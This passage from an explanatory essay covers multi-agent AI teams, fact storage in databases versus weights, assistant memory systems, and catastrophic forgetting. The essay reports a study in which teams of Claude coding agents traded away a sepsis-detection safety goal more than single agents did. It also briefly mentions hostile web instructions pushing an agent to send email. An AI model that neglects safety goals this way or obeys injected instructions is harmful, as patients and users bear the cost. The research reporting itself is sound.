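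Teams also did slightly worse than single agents at repairing software. Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of the tasks, because there is less left to improve and coordination takes just as much effort. They describe this as their best-supported finding, but the effect is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for all 260 combinations coming from only six sets of tasks. The tendency for teams to do well on tasks where single agents do well remains significant, but that is to be expected.

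Kimi K2.5 doesn't fit the 45% rule either. As a single agent it scored 60.6% on BrowseComp and 72.7% on WideSearch, and the swarm still did better. The results don't directly contradict each other, because Moonshot's swarm could do far more total work than its single agent, and its orchestrator had been trained to delegate. Messages between agents use up part of a fixed budget, but a larger budget can make a team worthwhile even if it wastes a good deal of effort. The models in the Google study are at least a year old, and its software tests used only 20 tasks per combination.

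Kim and colleagues also found a reason to temper expectations of trained orchestrators. In teams that mixed strong and weak models, strong subagents under a weak orchestrator did better than weak subagents under a strong one, in all three model families. They tested this on only one set of web searches, and as far as is publicly known, none of the models had Moonshot's kind of training. Still, the result suggests that good delegation can't make up for poor work by the subagents.

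Adding agents to a team eventually does more harm than good. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and worse with nine. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent in web development was lowest with about eight agents. This figure doesn't measure the quality of the websites, and total token use kept rising as the team grew.

### Who checks the whole

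A team can also finish every part of a task and still neglect the result as a whole. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single coding agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient on average. The agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice, because even a program that treated only 27 of the 28 sepsis patients in a group of 100, and no one else, would cost $1,445 per patient.

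The teams sacrificed more safety than the single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and only one to five points for two less capable models. But more capable models didn't always have larger gaps. On the other programming task, a news recommender that had to balance popularity against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

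Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have observed in human bystanders. Each coder had only one module to write, so the teams tested the finished program less often and were less likely to fix the harm when they noticed it. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but much less in the news task. The model that labeled these behaviors already knew how each run had turned out, which weakens the evidence, although it had to support each label with a quotation.

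Reviews and group chats did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write a document on the safety of the whole system and put one coder in charge of it, with authority to change any file. In these experiments, the scaffold contained the instructions to do this. Future training might teach orchestrators to assign this responsibility without such instructions, but a reward based only on speed and task scores, like Moonshot's, does little to train this behavior. Developers also can't assume that a model that behaves well alone will do so in a team. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so it isn't clear how general the problem is.

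### Could one long context replace the copies?

A single agent with a large enough context window could hold the entire task in context, which would remove one reason for using subagents. It would also avoid losing information between agents. A subagent's report always leaves something out, and the orchestrator may not detect that the missing detail was important. Kim and colleagues regard this loss as unavoidable when agents work in teams.

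But text that fits into the window can still be too much for the model to use well. GPT-5 had room for 272,000 tokens when it scored 0.1% on the 32,000-token list. Separate windows help because each copy has less to handle at once. This weakness may be temporary, since better training could help newer models use long inputs and make some subagents unnecessary. For some tasks, clearing the window is already a cheaper alternative. Kimi K2.5 got most of the way to the swarm's BrowseComp score with that method alone.

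A longer context window does not make a single agent faster. The agent can request several web pages at once, but it still writes its own text one token at a time. Five copies on separate hardware can write five reports in the time one copy takes to write one. A single agent could eventually write all five, so the main reason to keep parallel copies outside the weights is to save time. Training a model to reproduce a whole team's work in one text, as in the mathematics experiment, would lose that time saving.

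Developers can also give separate copies different permissions, and they keep these limits outside the model by choice. For example, a subagent that reads unfamiliar websites can work without access to the user's email, so hostile instructions on a web page can't make it send email. In the experiments on AI teams, the manager could read the shared files, but only the coders could edit them.

Training has already begun to move the skill of delegating into the weights. Moonshot used reinforcement learning, and the recursive models were trained on only 1,000 examples. The scaffold still provides everything the orchestrator delegates to. On BrowseComp, Kimi K2.5 could choose how many subagents to start and what to ask of them, but Moonshot's software ran the copies and limited the orchestrator to 15 steps and each subagent to 100.

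## Facts kept in a database or memorized in the weights

A model that has learned a procedure, such as multiplication, search or delegation, can apply it to new cases. Facts such as birthdays have to be stored individually, because one person's birthday can't be worked out from another's. Models store many facts in their weights, but AI products usually keep large collections of facts in a database and let the model look them up.

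*Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) directly compares keeping facts in a database with memorizing them in the weights. A workshop on agent memory at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 lists the paper as *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*.

### Memorizing and querying

The study uses questions about invented people, such as when Kenny McRoy was born. A memorizing model has to answer immediately with the date, 19 May 1998, so the date must be in its weights. A querying model first writes a request, "FIND birth_date FOR Kenny McRoy". The scaffold sends this to a database and pastes the result into the context window, and the model puts the date into a sentence. The querying model's weights have to store how to write the request, but they don't need to store any facts about Kenny McRoy.

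The limit on memorizing follows from a counting argument. A model with P weights of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) possible settings, and each setting produces one fixed set of answers. In the experiments, every person had a birthplace, a birth date, an address and an occupation, with 7, 16,800, 213 and 100 possible values. Multiplying these gives about 2.5 billion possible records per person, or 31.2 bits of information. To be able to learn any collection of records about N people, a model therefore needs

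P ≥ 31.2 · N / b.

With 16-bit weights, storing these facts takes at least 2,000 weights for 1,000 people and two million for a million people. Real models store far fewer than 16 bits of knowledge per weight, so they need many more weights.

Houliston and colleagues describe a transformer with at most eight layers that can query a database of any size. It recognizes from the wording which attribute the question is about, writes the standard request for that attribute, copies the name from the question, and then copies the database's answer into a sentence. Copying works the same way for every name, so the number of weights doesn't depend on how many people the database covers. That number grows at most with the square of the number of attributes, because the model has to recognize each kind of question. The proof assumes that names and answers fit into the context window, and it doesn't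 guarantee that training will find these weights.

The database still has to store the same 31.2 bits per person, so querying only moves the information to a disk. A large enough model could also memorize any particular database. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (2026) proves something similar for recurrent networks, which can reproduce any tool with a finite number of states but gain expressive power from an unlimited external tape. Facts therefore have to stay outside the weights only when there are too many for a model of a given size.

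### How small models learned to look things up

To test the theory, Houliston and colleagues trained two-layer models with 2,000 to 600,000 weights and looked for the smallest that could recall 95% of the facts. Each additional fact required roughly eight more weights. Since a fact in this data contains 7.8 bits on average, these models stored about one bit per weight. For small collections, the number of weights needed grew somewhat more slowly than the theorem suggests, and Houliston and colleagues do not explain why.

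The querying models also needed more weights as the number of facts grew, but only up to about 1,000 facts. Below that number, they memorized the answers even though they had a database, and on a new database they did worse than a model that gives the same answer to every question. Training data with more facts was varied enough for them to learn the general form of a request, which also worked on databases they had never seen.

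### Where the two-bit estimate comes from

The usual estimate is that a model can memorize about two bits of factual knowledge per weight. It comes from *Physics of Language Models*, in which Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on invented biographies of up to 20 million people. They had drawn the details at random, so they knew exactly how much information the biographies contained. For example, each birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, which is about 16 bits. They used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored, then divided this by the number of weights. The result was close to two for models of many sizes and designs.

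A model stores two bits per weight only after seeing each fact about 1,000 times during training. With 100 exposures, it stores about one. Compressing the trained weights to 8 bits each did not reduce the amount stored, but compressing them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per weight. When the training data contained seven parts junk to one part useful text, with 100 exposures per fact, models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Putting a special token in front of the useful text raised this to half.

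Other experiments give different figures. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per weight for another family of small transformers. Two bits is therefore a reasonable round estimate, but it could easily be off by a factor of two in either direction.

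### The world's records and one user's notes

At two bits per weight, a model with four billion weights can hold about eight billion bits, or one gigabyte. For comparison, Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits would be more than enough for the contents of English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

A model can memorize very little compared with all the records that people keep. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) estimate that memorizing the 15 billion facts in Wikidata, a public database, would take a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data. They extrapolated from models with at most half a billion weights, so the figure is rough. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion weights, but it would need nearly all of them for Wikidata alone, which doesn't include the world's hospital records or company accounts.

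One user's notes would take up little of a model's capacity. Five megabytes of notes, or about five million characters, come to 40 million bits, which is 0.5% of what the four-billion-weight model can hold. The true share is probably smaller because ordinary text is repetitive. Even if the model stored only half a bit per weight, the notes would take up just 2%. Limited capacity is a good reason to keep the world's records outside the weights, but it can't explain why products also keep one user's notes outside them.

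The number of weights needed could become a problem if the same weights had to hold every user's notes. At 20 million weights per user, a million users would need 20 trillion. A developer could avoid this by giving each user a separate set of added weights, such as a LoRA adapter.

Training new facts into a model's weights is harder than finding room for them. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes attempts to add 10,000 made-up facts to a model with 1.7 billion weights. With one method, the model learned 4,130 of them, or about 49,000 bits. At two bits per weight, its capacity would be 3.4 billion bits. The paper attributes the shortfall to the training process rather than a lack of space.

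### What memorizing did to other abilities

Training new facts into an existing model can also damage its existing abilities. Houliston and colleagues trained six pretrained models, with 135 million to 8 billion weights, on 500 to 50,000 invented facts until each model could recall at least 95% of them. They also tested the models on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible of four endings to a passage.

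Memorizing facts lowered the models' HellaSwag scores, especially for small models and large sets of facts. Larger models declined less, but they also got worse beyond about 10,000 facts. The models that learned to query a database kept almost all of their ability. In the runs with 500 facts, even the worst retained at least 98% of its original score. The querying models learned the request format in fewer than 20 training steps, regardless of the number of facts, while memorizing took longer as that number grew.

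Houliston and colleagues attribute the damage partly to limited capacity, but their numbers make this unlikely. The 50,000 facts contain about 390,000 bits, while the smallest model should have room for 270 million. Even if that model was already full, storing the facts would have displaced only about 0.14% of its contents. Most of the damage also happened early in training, while the later steps mainly improved recall of the last few percent. A more likely explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training disturbs weights that other abilities depend on. Methods for adding facts after release try to prevent this.

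### Limited storage and confident false answers

Models often give false answers with great confidence. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, February 2026) proves that doing so can be the most efficient use of limited storage.

Their theorem concerns a model that reads statements, such as "Kenny McRoy was born on 19 May 1998", and scores how likely each is to be one of the facts it has learned. The facts follow no pattern, and plausible false statements vastly outnumber them. With too little storage, we might expect the model to forget some facts or to be unsure about all of them. But under the standard training measure, the best strategy is to give every fact the same high score and most false statements a score of zero. The remaining false statements, a fraction q, get the same high score as the facts. The storage this takes per fact is

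log₂(1/q) bits.

A guest list that stores only a short code for each name has the same problem. All the guests get in, but so does any stranger whose name has the same code as a guest's.

With 10 bits per fact, about one false statement in 1,000 gets the high score. Kenny McRoy's birthday is one of 16,800 possible dates, so about 16 wrong dates would score as high as the right one. With 20 bits, there would probably be none. Raising the cutoff for accepting a statement wouldn't help, because any cutoff that excludes these false statements also excludes all the facts. A different scoring strategy can reject more false statements, but without more storage it must also reject more true ones.

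The experiments agree fairly well with the theory. Guo and Li trained small transformers to recognize 15,145 random strings of letters, and the models also gave high scores to some strings that weren't on the list. The models stored about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. When the team trained adapters for a two-billion-weight model on made-up ID numbers and real book numbers, the excess was 14–22%.

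In the theorem, storage means only the capacity that training devotes to these facts, which can be far less than the model's total capacity. The adapters stored only about 0.17 to 0.27 bits per added weight. A model with plenty of room could therefore still give confident false answers about a user's notes if training recorded them poorly. The theorem doesn't establish how many errors in commercial models have this cause, but it does provide a good reason to use a database, which can store every fact in full.

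### Estimating a model's size from obscure facts

If each arbitrary fact takes up a fixed amount of space in a model's weights, the number of facts stored there should indicate the model's size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, April 2026) tests this with 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity, on subjects such as the founding years of museums and the research fields of little-known computer scientists.

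Across 93 open models of known size, the score rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in weights. Size estimates based on this trend are rough, with a 90% range from about a third of the estimate to three times as much. For example, the method estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion weights, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. It also underestimates the size of models that often decline to answer. It estimates 236 billion weights for Claude Opus 4.8 and about 1.3 trillion for the older Opus 4.6, a difference Li attributes to more frequent refusals by Opus 4.8.

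Li also claims that better training does not compress such facts. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a science test that relies heavily on reasoning, scores at a given size rose by about two points a month.

This is strong evidence that factual recall hasn't improved nearly as fast as reasoning, but it doesn't rule out slower progress. The 95% confidence interval extends to 0.33 points a month, and at that rate a model could match one about 1.8 times its size from a year earlier. More frequent refusals in newer models could also hide some improvement. Li also sorted the questions using a series of reference models of increasing size, and dropped those that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. This makes the scores depend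 more on size than they would without the filtering. Allen-Zhu and Li's results also show that, even if there is a ceiling, training affects how much of its capacity a model uses.

### Facts that follow from a rule

A model can store facts in much less space if they follow from a rule. A table of all the products of two four-digit numbers would take hundreds of millions of weights at two bits each, but a very small two-layer model learned to calculate them. Partial regularities also save space. In one of Houliston and colleagues' experiments, people with the same surname tended to share a birthplace, an address and an occupation, and the model needed fewer weights when this tendency was stronger.

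But a model saves space only if it learns the rule and can apply it when answering. Lu and colleagues trained small models on company records. The models saved space on related attributes, such as a company's type and its type code, but not when they learned both who ran a company and which company that person ran. They also stored the time between two companies' founding dates as if it were a separate fact, although it follows from the dates. These models had to answer directly, whereas a model using a chain of thought could recall both dates and subtract one from the other.

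Arbitrary facts can also be compressed a little, because a model can learn which values are plausible. Li gives the example of a founding year, which might fall anywhere within about 500 years. Picking one year out of 500 takes about nine bits, and better training can't reduce this unless the model learns something else that narrows down the date.

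## Memory from one session to the next

AI assistants keep each user's notes in files and databases and load some of them into the context window when they might be useful, even though one user's notes would fit easily into a model's weights. Training has still changed this kind of memory by teaching models to write better notes and use them better.

### What Claude and ChatGPT keep

Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes two ways for Claude to use earlier conversations. The model saves short entries, sorted by topic, during a conversation. On paid plans, it can also search old chats with a tool call. Each project (a group of related chats and files) has its own memory. The model normally uses this alongside the user's general memory, but users can keep the two separate.

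When OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in April 2024, ChatGPT usually saved a fact only if the user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip, and the entries often went out of date. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, from June 2026, describes a background process that reads past chats and keeps rewriting a summary of the user. After a trip to Singapore, for example, the process changes the note from a future trip to a past one. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, answers can also draw on saved entries, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail.

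Claude Code's project notes, whether the developers or the model wrote them, are also only text in the context window. Anthropic points out that they guide the model's behavior but don't enforce it. Anthropic also offers a memory tool that lets developers building their own products decide where to store notes.

Compaction summaries do a related job within a single long session.

### Following one fact for a week

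Suppose a user is planning a conference with Claude. On Monday, while asking about catering, the user mentions that the event has moved from Leeds to York. A week later, the user opens a new chat and asks for hotels near the venue.

The fact can get lost in the first conversation. The user never asked Claude to remember the move, so the model has to recognize that it will matter later. It may save nothing, or save that the venue has changed without recording the new city. It may also write a new entry about York and leave in place an older one that mentions Leeds. It can't save anything if the chat was incognito, or if the user has a company account whose owner hasn't turned memory on.

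A good entry helps only if the scaffold puts it into the new context window. If there is no entry, the model can search the old chats, but only if it recognizes that there is something to look for. A search from outside a project doesn't cover the chats inside it, so it will miss the first conversation if that took place in a project. Even when the right entry is in the context window, the model may overlook it, or find both cities and pick Leeds.

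In ChatGPT, the background process might pick up the move to York even if the model saved nothing during the conversation. But it doesn't keep every detail, and OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* recommends explicitly saving anything that ChatGPT should always take into account. In Claude Code, only the start of the model's own notes loads automatically, so a fact further down reaches the context window only if the model opens the rest of the file.

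The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT recalled facts about the user in 41.5% of cases with its 2024 memory system, 67.9% with the 2025 version and 82.8% with the 2026 version. Its score for following preferences, such as a vegetarian diet, rose from 31.4% to 71.3%. On questions whose answer depends on how much time has passed, its score rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%.

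The newest system still fails on about one fact in six and one time-dependent question in four. OpenAI designed these tests itself. They compare the product as it was in different years, so some of the improvement may come from better models rather than the new memory system.

### Training a model to keep notes

A language model can make basic mistakes when it maintains notes. *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a conversation in which a man named Andrew adopts a dog, Buddy, and later a second dog, Scout. An untrained model treated the second adoption as a contradiction of the first, so it deleted the entries about Buddy and added one about Scout. After training, the model rewrote the existing entry to mention both dogs.

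Yan and colleagues trained one model to manage the notes and another to answer questions from them. For each new fact, the manager can add an entry, update one, delete one or do nothing. The answering model, whose weights stay fixed at this stage, then uses the updated notes to answer a question. The manager gets a reward if the answer exactly matches the correct one, so nobody has to label its individual choices as right or wrong. The answering model is trained separately to pick out the useful entries from 60 that look relevant before it answers. The training set contained only 152 questions.

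The main test was LoCoMo, a set of long conversations with questions about them. For Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion weights, the score given by an AI judge rose from 45.7 using Mem0, an existing memory system, to 62.7.

Reinforcement learning may not account for most of the gain. A version trained only to imitate examples from GPT-5 scored 58.8. With Qwen 2.5 7B, imitation scored 61.1 and reinforcement learning scored 61.5. Much of the gain also seems to come from using the notes better rather than writing them better, since the score was only 47.8 when the answering model had no training.

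LoCoMo is also an easy test of memory by current standards. Its conversations average about 26,000 tokens, so a newer model could fit an entire conversation into its context window and do without notes. *DeltaMem* (2026) points out that Memory-R1 was trained directly on LoCoMo, unlike the untrained systems it was compared with. However, the trained models also did better on two other sets of conversations without further training.

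A reward that depends only on the final answer gives no feedback on notes that no question happens to need. *DeltaMem* therefore uses a reward with three parts:

reward = 0.1 · (correct format) + 0.1 · (finding the existing entries) + 0.8 · (quality of the updated notes)

For the last part, a program compares the updated notes with reference notes that another process generated. This comparison covers far more of the model's decisions, but the model can only learn to be as good as the reference notes.

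*AtomMem* (2026) tracks how a model's use of its notes changes during reinforcement learning. At first the model mostly read its notes and hardly maintained them. Later it read them much less often and created, updated and deleted far more entries. It still updated entries less often than it created them, but accuracy dropped substantially on every test when it couldn't update them. Preventing it from deleting entries made little difference, probably because the facts in these tests rarely contradicted one another. Updating and deleting both mattered more when the number of entries was limited.

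Contradictions like the one between Leeds and York are common in real use, so these tests probably understate the value of deletion. Deletion may also be rare in practice. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) applied Memory-R1's instructions to 1,400 sessions with 40 invented users, and updates and deletions together made up 3% of about 65,000 operations. In 89% of cases the manager made no change. Most existing entries don't need to change when a new fact arrives, so this isn't necessarily a fault.

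### Summarizing during a long task

In *MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025), note-keeping is part of the model's reasoning. After each search, the model writes a new internal state that combines what it still needs from the previous state with what it has just found. The scaffold then deletes the old state and the search results. The model loses anything it didn't copy, so it can earn the reward for a correct final answer only by keeping the right information. The reward includes no separate bonus for a short state.

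Because the scaffold deletes text during a task, MEM1 required a change to the training method. Ordinary training treats a task as one continuous text, in which each token can depend on everything before it. For each token, MEM1 hid the text that the scaffold had already deleted when the model produced that token, so that training matched actual use.

The team also made the tasks longer by combining several questions into one. MEM1 was trained on pairs of questions but could still handle sets of 16. On those, it performed 3.5 times as well as a standard Qwen model with twice as many weights and used 3.7 times less memory. The comparison favors MEM1, however, because the larger model had no training on these tasks. Compared with the best systems that still worked at this length, MEM1 was 1.78 times as fast and its peak memory use was 1.27 times lower.

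GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a commercial example of a model trained to use compaction. It can work over millions of tokens in a single task, according to OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025). The Decoder reported internal runs of more than 24 hours, though OpenAI gave no details of the work. A long run doesn't prove that the summaries were good. A better test would compare the model with an otherwise identical one that used the same compaction software but wasn't trained to use it.

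A separate memory component can still help a capable agent. *MemoBrain* (Qian, Cao and Liu, 2026) adds a memory model with eight billion weights to existing research agents. After each stage, the memory model records the question, the information used and the outcome, and links this record to the earlier findings it depends on. When the agent's context window gets too full, the memory model replaces finished lines of inquiry with their conclusions. It keeps only a brief reminder of each failed attempt, so that the agent doesn't repeat it.

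On BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of web pages, MemoBrain raised the score of the agent DeepResearch-30B-A3B from 51.9% to 60.4% and that of GLM-4.6 from 48.2% to 55.1%. DeepResearch-30B-A3B also made about 27 searches per question instead of 17, which may account for part of its gain, but GLM-4.6 improved with slightly fewer searches than before.

In MemoBrain, training the memory model mattered more than its size. A Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights but without this training often made invalid changes that disrupted the agent's work, even though it had the same instructions. MemoBrain's know-how is therefore in the weights of a second model. Qian and colleagues did not give the research agents equivalent training in managing their own context, so the experiment doesn't show that the second model is necessary. MemoBrain also starts each task with an empty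 memory and keeps nothing afterwards.

### When new notes break old behavior

Fixed weights protect a model from catastrophic forgetting, but the system around it can still lose abilities. Suppose an agent learns from one task to explain its answers in full sentences and saves this as general advice. It may then fail an arithmetic task that it used to pass, because the program that checks the answers accepts only a bare number.

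Kang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Continual Learning*, call this harness-level forgetting and describe a way to limit it. Their system keeps the model's weights fixed. After a task, the model proposes changes to its prompts, notes, stored skills or the rules for choosing among them. The scaffold tests the new version before it replaces the old one. It accepts the change only if the output is still valid and

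Δ ≥ δ and D ≤ B.

Here Δ is the improvement on the current task, and δ is the smallest improvement that counts. D is the number of earlier test cases that the old version solves and the new one fails, and B is the largest number of these failures the developer will tolerate.

The team tried four values of B with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which worked through four sets of text questions one after another. Forgetting is the average drop from the best score on each earlier set to the final score on that set.

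| Losses allowed per update (B) | Final average accuracy | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.25% | 0.39 points |
| 1 | 63.46% | 1.22 points |
| 3 | 62.04% | 2.00 points |
| No limit | 60.13% | 3.45 points |

Forgetting rose steadily as the limit became looser. The differences in accuracy are small and could be partly due to chance. Some forgetting remained even when B was zero, because the scaffold checks only a sample of earlier cases.

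Forgetting was more severe on ALFWorld's household tasks. Qwen3.5-9B lost an average of 10.9 points on earlier kinds of task with no limit, compared with 2.6 points under the strictest limit. It still finished slightly higher with no limit, at 63.0% against 61.7%, because it learned more from the later tasks. The best competing memory system reached 60.7%, and a fixed scaffold reached 47.1%.

The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) is more optimistic about skills that an agent stores as separate pieces of code, since adding a new one leaves the old ones intact. The old code does stay intact, but the agent also has to choose the right skill, and changing the rules for choosing can break a procedure that used to work. This kind of forgetting is at least easier to reverse than forgetting in the weights, because a developer can restore an earlier version of the files.

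### Could notes replace learning on the job?

Some people argue that if nobody finds a reliable way to update a model's weights while it works, good notes and long context windows could do nearly as well. After each task, the model would write a few short notes, which the scaffold loads every time, and detailed documentation, which the model can look up when needed. A model that answers a company's phones might keep a short note that the office closes early on Fridays, and document every unusual complaint on disk.

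The short notes would eventually fill the context window, but this could take a while. Say that the window holds a million tokens and a task needs half of them. If the model completes ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of notes for each, the other half lasts

500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days.

At 100 tokens per task, it lasts 500 days. By then the developer would probably have released a better model, which could take over the notes and shorten them. New releases would still improve general ability, and the notes would supply whatever is specific to the job.

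This calculation assumes that a model can use half a million tokens of notes well. GPT-5 failed on a far shorter list of entries, which is a reason to doubt this, though later models may do better. The scaffold would also have to supply all the notes in every session, which takes computing power even if the provider stores some of the results for reuse.

Writing the notes is difficult too, because the model has to judge what a fresh copy of itself wouldn't already know. Supporters of the idea propose to train this directly. The model completes a task and writes its notes, and then a fresh copy attempts further tasks with those notes in its context window. The reward would be roughly

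reward = average score on all the tasks − λ · (length of the notes),

where λ sets how heavily length counts. Most of the further tasks would be similar to the first, so that general lessons pay off. A few would be unrelated, so that the model also learns to ignore notes that don't apply. A chain of many tasks would reward the model for correcting old notes as well as for adding new ones.

The full loop is only a proposal, but its main idea already works on a small scale. Memory-R1 rewards a model for notes that later lead to correct answers. However, its questions are about the conversation the notes came from, and the proposed loop would need notes that help with new work.

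A common-sense objection is that notes carry facts much better than skills. A note that a program's tests assume Greenwich time is useful as soon as a model reads it, but a page of advice about chess won't turn a beginner into a strong player. Note-keeping is itself a skill. The model that deleted Buddy was given written instructions on when to add, update and delete entries, and the untrained memory model in the MemoBrain experiments also had instructions, but both needed training to do the job properly.

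Some results by Kang and colleagues count against the objection. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash a series of 50 Minecraft tasks that ranged from collecting materials to multi-step crafting. With a fixed scaffold, the model got stuck after 15. With notes and reusable skills from its own experience, it completed all 50, although its weights were the same.

Text from a stronger model can also help a weaker one. Qwen3-4B averaged 35.1% on four tasks when it wrote the updates to its own scaffold and 45.75% when the larger Qwen3.6-27B wrote them, taking about as long per question. In *Continual Harness*, agents that refined their own instructions, skills and notes while playing Pokémon closed most of the gap to an expert-designed scaffold. The size of the gain depended on how capable the model was.

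Notes can raise a model's score without teaching it a new skill. Kang and colleagues' system raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 65.2% to 96.0%. Current models normally get nearly all of these problems right, so the system's notes probably corrected how the model presented its answers and taught it little mathematics.

Notes seem to work well for skills made up of steps the model can already carry out, such as a crafting sequence. There is much less evidence that they work for skills that depend on fine judgment or long practice. None of these experiments followed a model through months of work in one job, which is the situation the argument concerns.

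### Why the store stays outside

Even if the weights could hold each user's notes perfectly, developers would have reasons to keep the notes in an outside store. When notes are stored outside, one set of weights can serve everyone, and a data center can process many users' requests together. If each of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users had personal weights, OpenAI would have to store and load them separately, and probably train them again for every new model. Text notes work with a new model immediately. They can also move between companies, and Anthropic has an experimental feature for importing them from other AI assistants.

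Users can also read and correct memory stored as text, whereas nobody can open a model's weights and edit a sentence. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, a correction to one entry applies to every conversation from then on. The conference organizer could open the entry about the venue and replace Leeds with York.

Storing memories outside the weights also lets developers restrict what is saved. By default, Claude doesn't save information about sensitive subjects such as health or religion, though users can change this. It never saves government ID numbers or financial account numbers, even if a user asks.

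Memories can be hard to delete even when they are stored outside the model's weights. In the current version of Claude, deleting a chat leaves the memory entries that came from it, whereas the older version also removed the chat's contents from its summary. To remove a fact from ChatGPT, a user may have to delete a saved entry, the original chat and any files that mention the fact, and disconnect an app. The summary page doesn't show everything that ChatGPT can draw on, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted entries for up to 30 days.

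OpenAI may also use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models, unless the user has turned this off. Deleting an entry doesn't undo training that has already used it.

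## Writing new knowledge into the weights after release

A developer could keep training a model after its release, so that what it learns in one task changes the weights it uses for the next, instead of saving notes for it to read in its next session. Researchers have worked on this for decades. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what the network learned earlier. Several recent methods reduce the damage considerably, though tests have mostly used small models and short sequences of tasks.

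### How learning one thing erases another

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, and a model with only two weights is enough to show how it happens. Suppose the model predicts the bill at a pizzeria:

bill = p × (number of pizzas) + d × (number of drinks)

The model first learns that a pizza and a drink together cost $12, and training ends with p = 8 for the pizza and d = 4 for the drink. It then has to learn that a pizza alone costs $10. It predicts $8, so training raises p to 10 and leaves d at 4, because this order has no drink. The model now gets the new bill right, but it predicts $14 for a pizza and a drink instead of $12.

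This happens because both tasks use the weight p. In general, a training step of size η on task B changes the model's output on task A by about

−η · (∇f_A · ∇L_B).

Here ∇f_A lists how strongly each weight affects the output on task A, and ∇L_B lists how strongly each affects the error on task B. We multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the products. For the pizzeria, ∇f_A is (1, 1). With squared error, ∇L_B starts at (−4, 0), so a step of size 0.1 raises the prediction for a pizza and a drink from $12 to $12.40. If the two tasks depended on entirely different weights, the sum would be zero, and training on one would not change the output on the other.

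The model could hold both facts, since p = 10 and d = 2 give the right answer to both. Training would have reached these values if it had alternated between the two bills. Developers do the same with large models by mixing old material into the new, which is called replay or rehearsal. But the amount of old material keeps growing, and replay would also have to cover the abilities that a modern language model learned in each of its several rounds of training.

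Another option is to take smaller training steps, but then the model learns less. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues at Meta measured this trade-off in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). They trained all 1.3 billion weights of a model on 1,000 trivia facts, then tested it on those facts and on Natural Questions, a separate set of general questions. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely the answers match the correct ones.

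| Size of training step | Score on new facts | Score on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The smallest steps probably left the model almost unchanged. As the steps got larger, the model learned more of the new facts but did worse on the other questions, until the largest steps ruined its performance on both.

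### Changing only a few memory slots

The formula suggests storing each new fact in weights that little else depends on. Lin and colleagues did this with a memory layer, which replaces an ordinary layer in the middle of the network. The layer contains a million slots, each with a key for finding it and a value of 1,024 numbers. For each token, the layer makes four lookups, each retrieving the 32 slots whose keys match best.

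Training only the slots that a new fact uses isn't selective enough, because some of them also help with grammar or other general tasks. The method therefore gives each slot a score:

score = (slot's share of the lookups for the new text) × ln((B + 1) / (b + 1))

B is the number of batches in a sample of general text, here 1,000, and b is how many of those batches used the slot. If all 1,000 used it, the logarithm is ln(1) = 0, so the slot scores zero however often it is used for the new fact. If none did, the logarithm is about 6.9. Search engines have long used the same formula to find the words that distinguish one document from others.

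Training then changes only the values of the 500 highest-scoring slots, about half a million of the billion numbers in the memory layer. Many facts need even fewer slots. Learning that the cat in the British sitcom *Rising Damp* is called Vienna required changing only 25.

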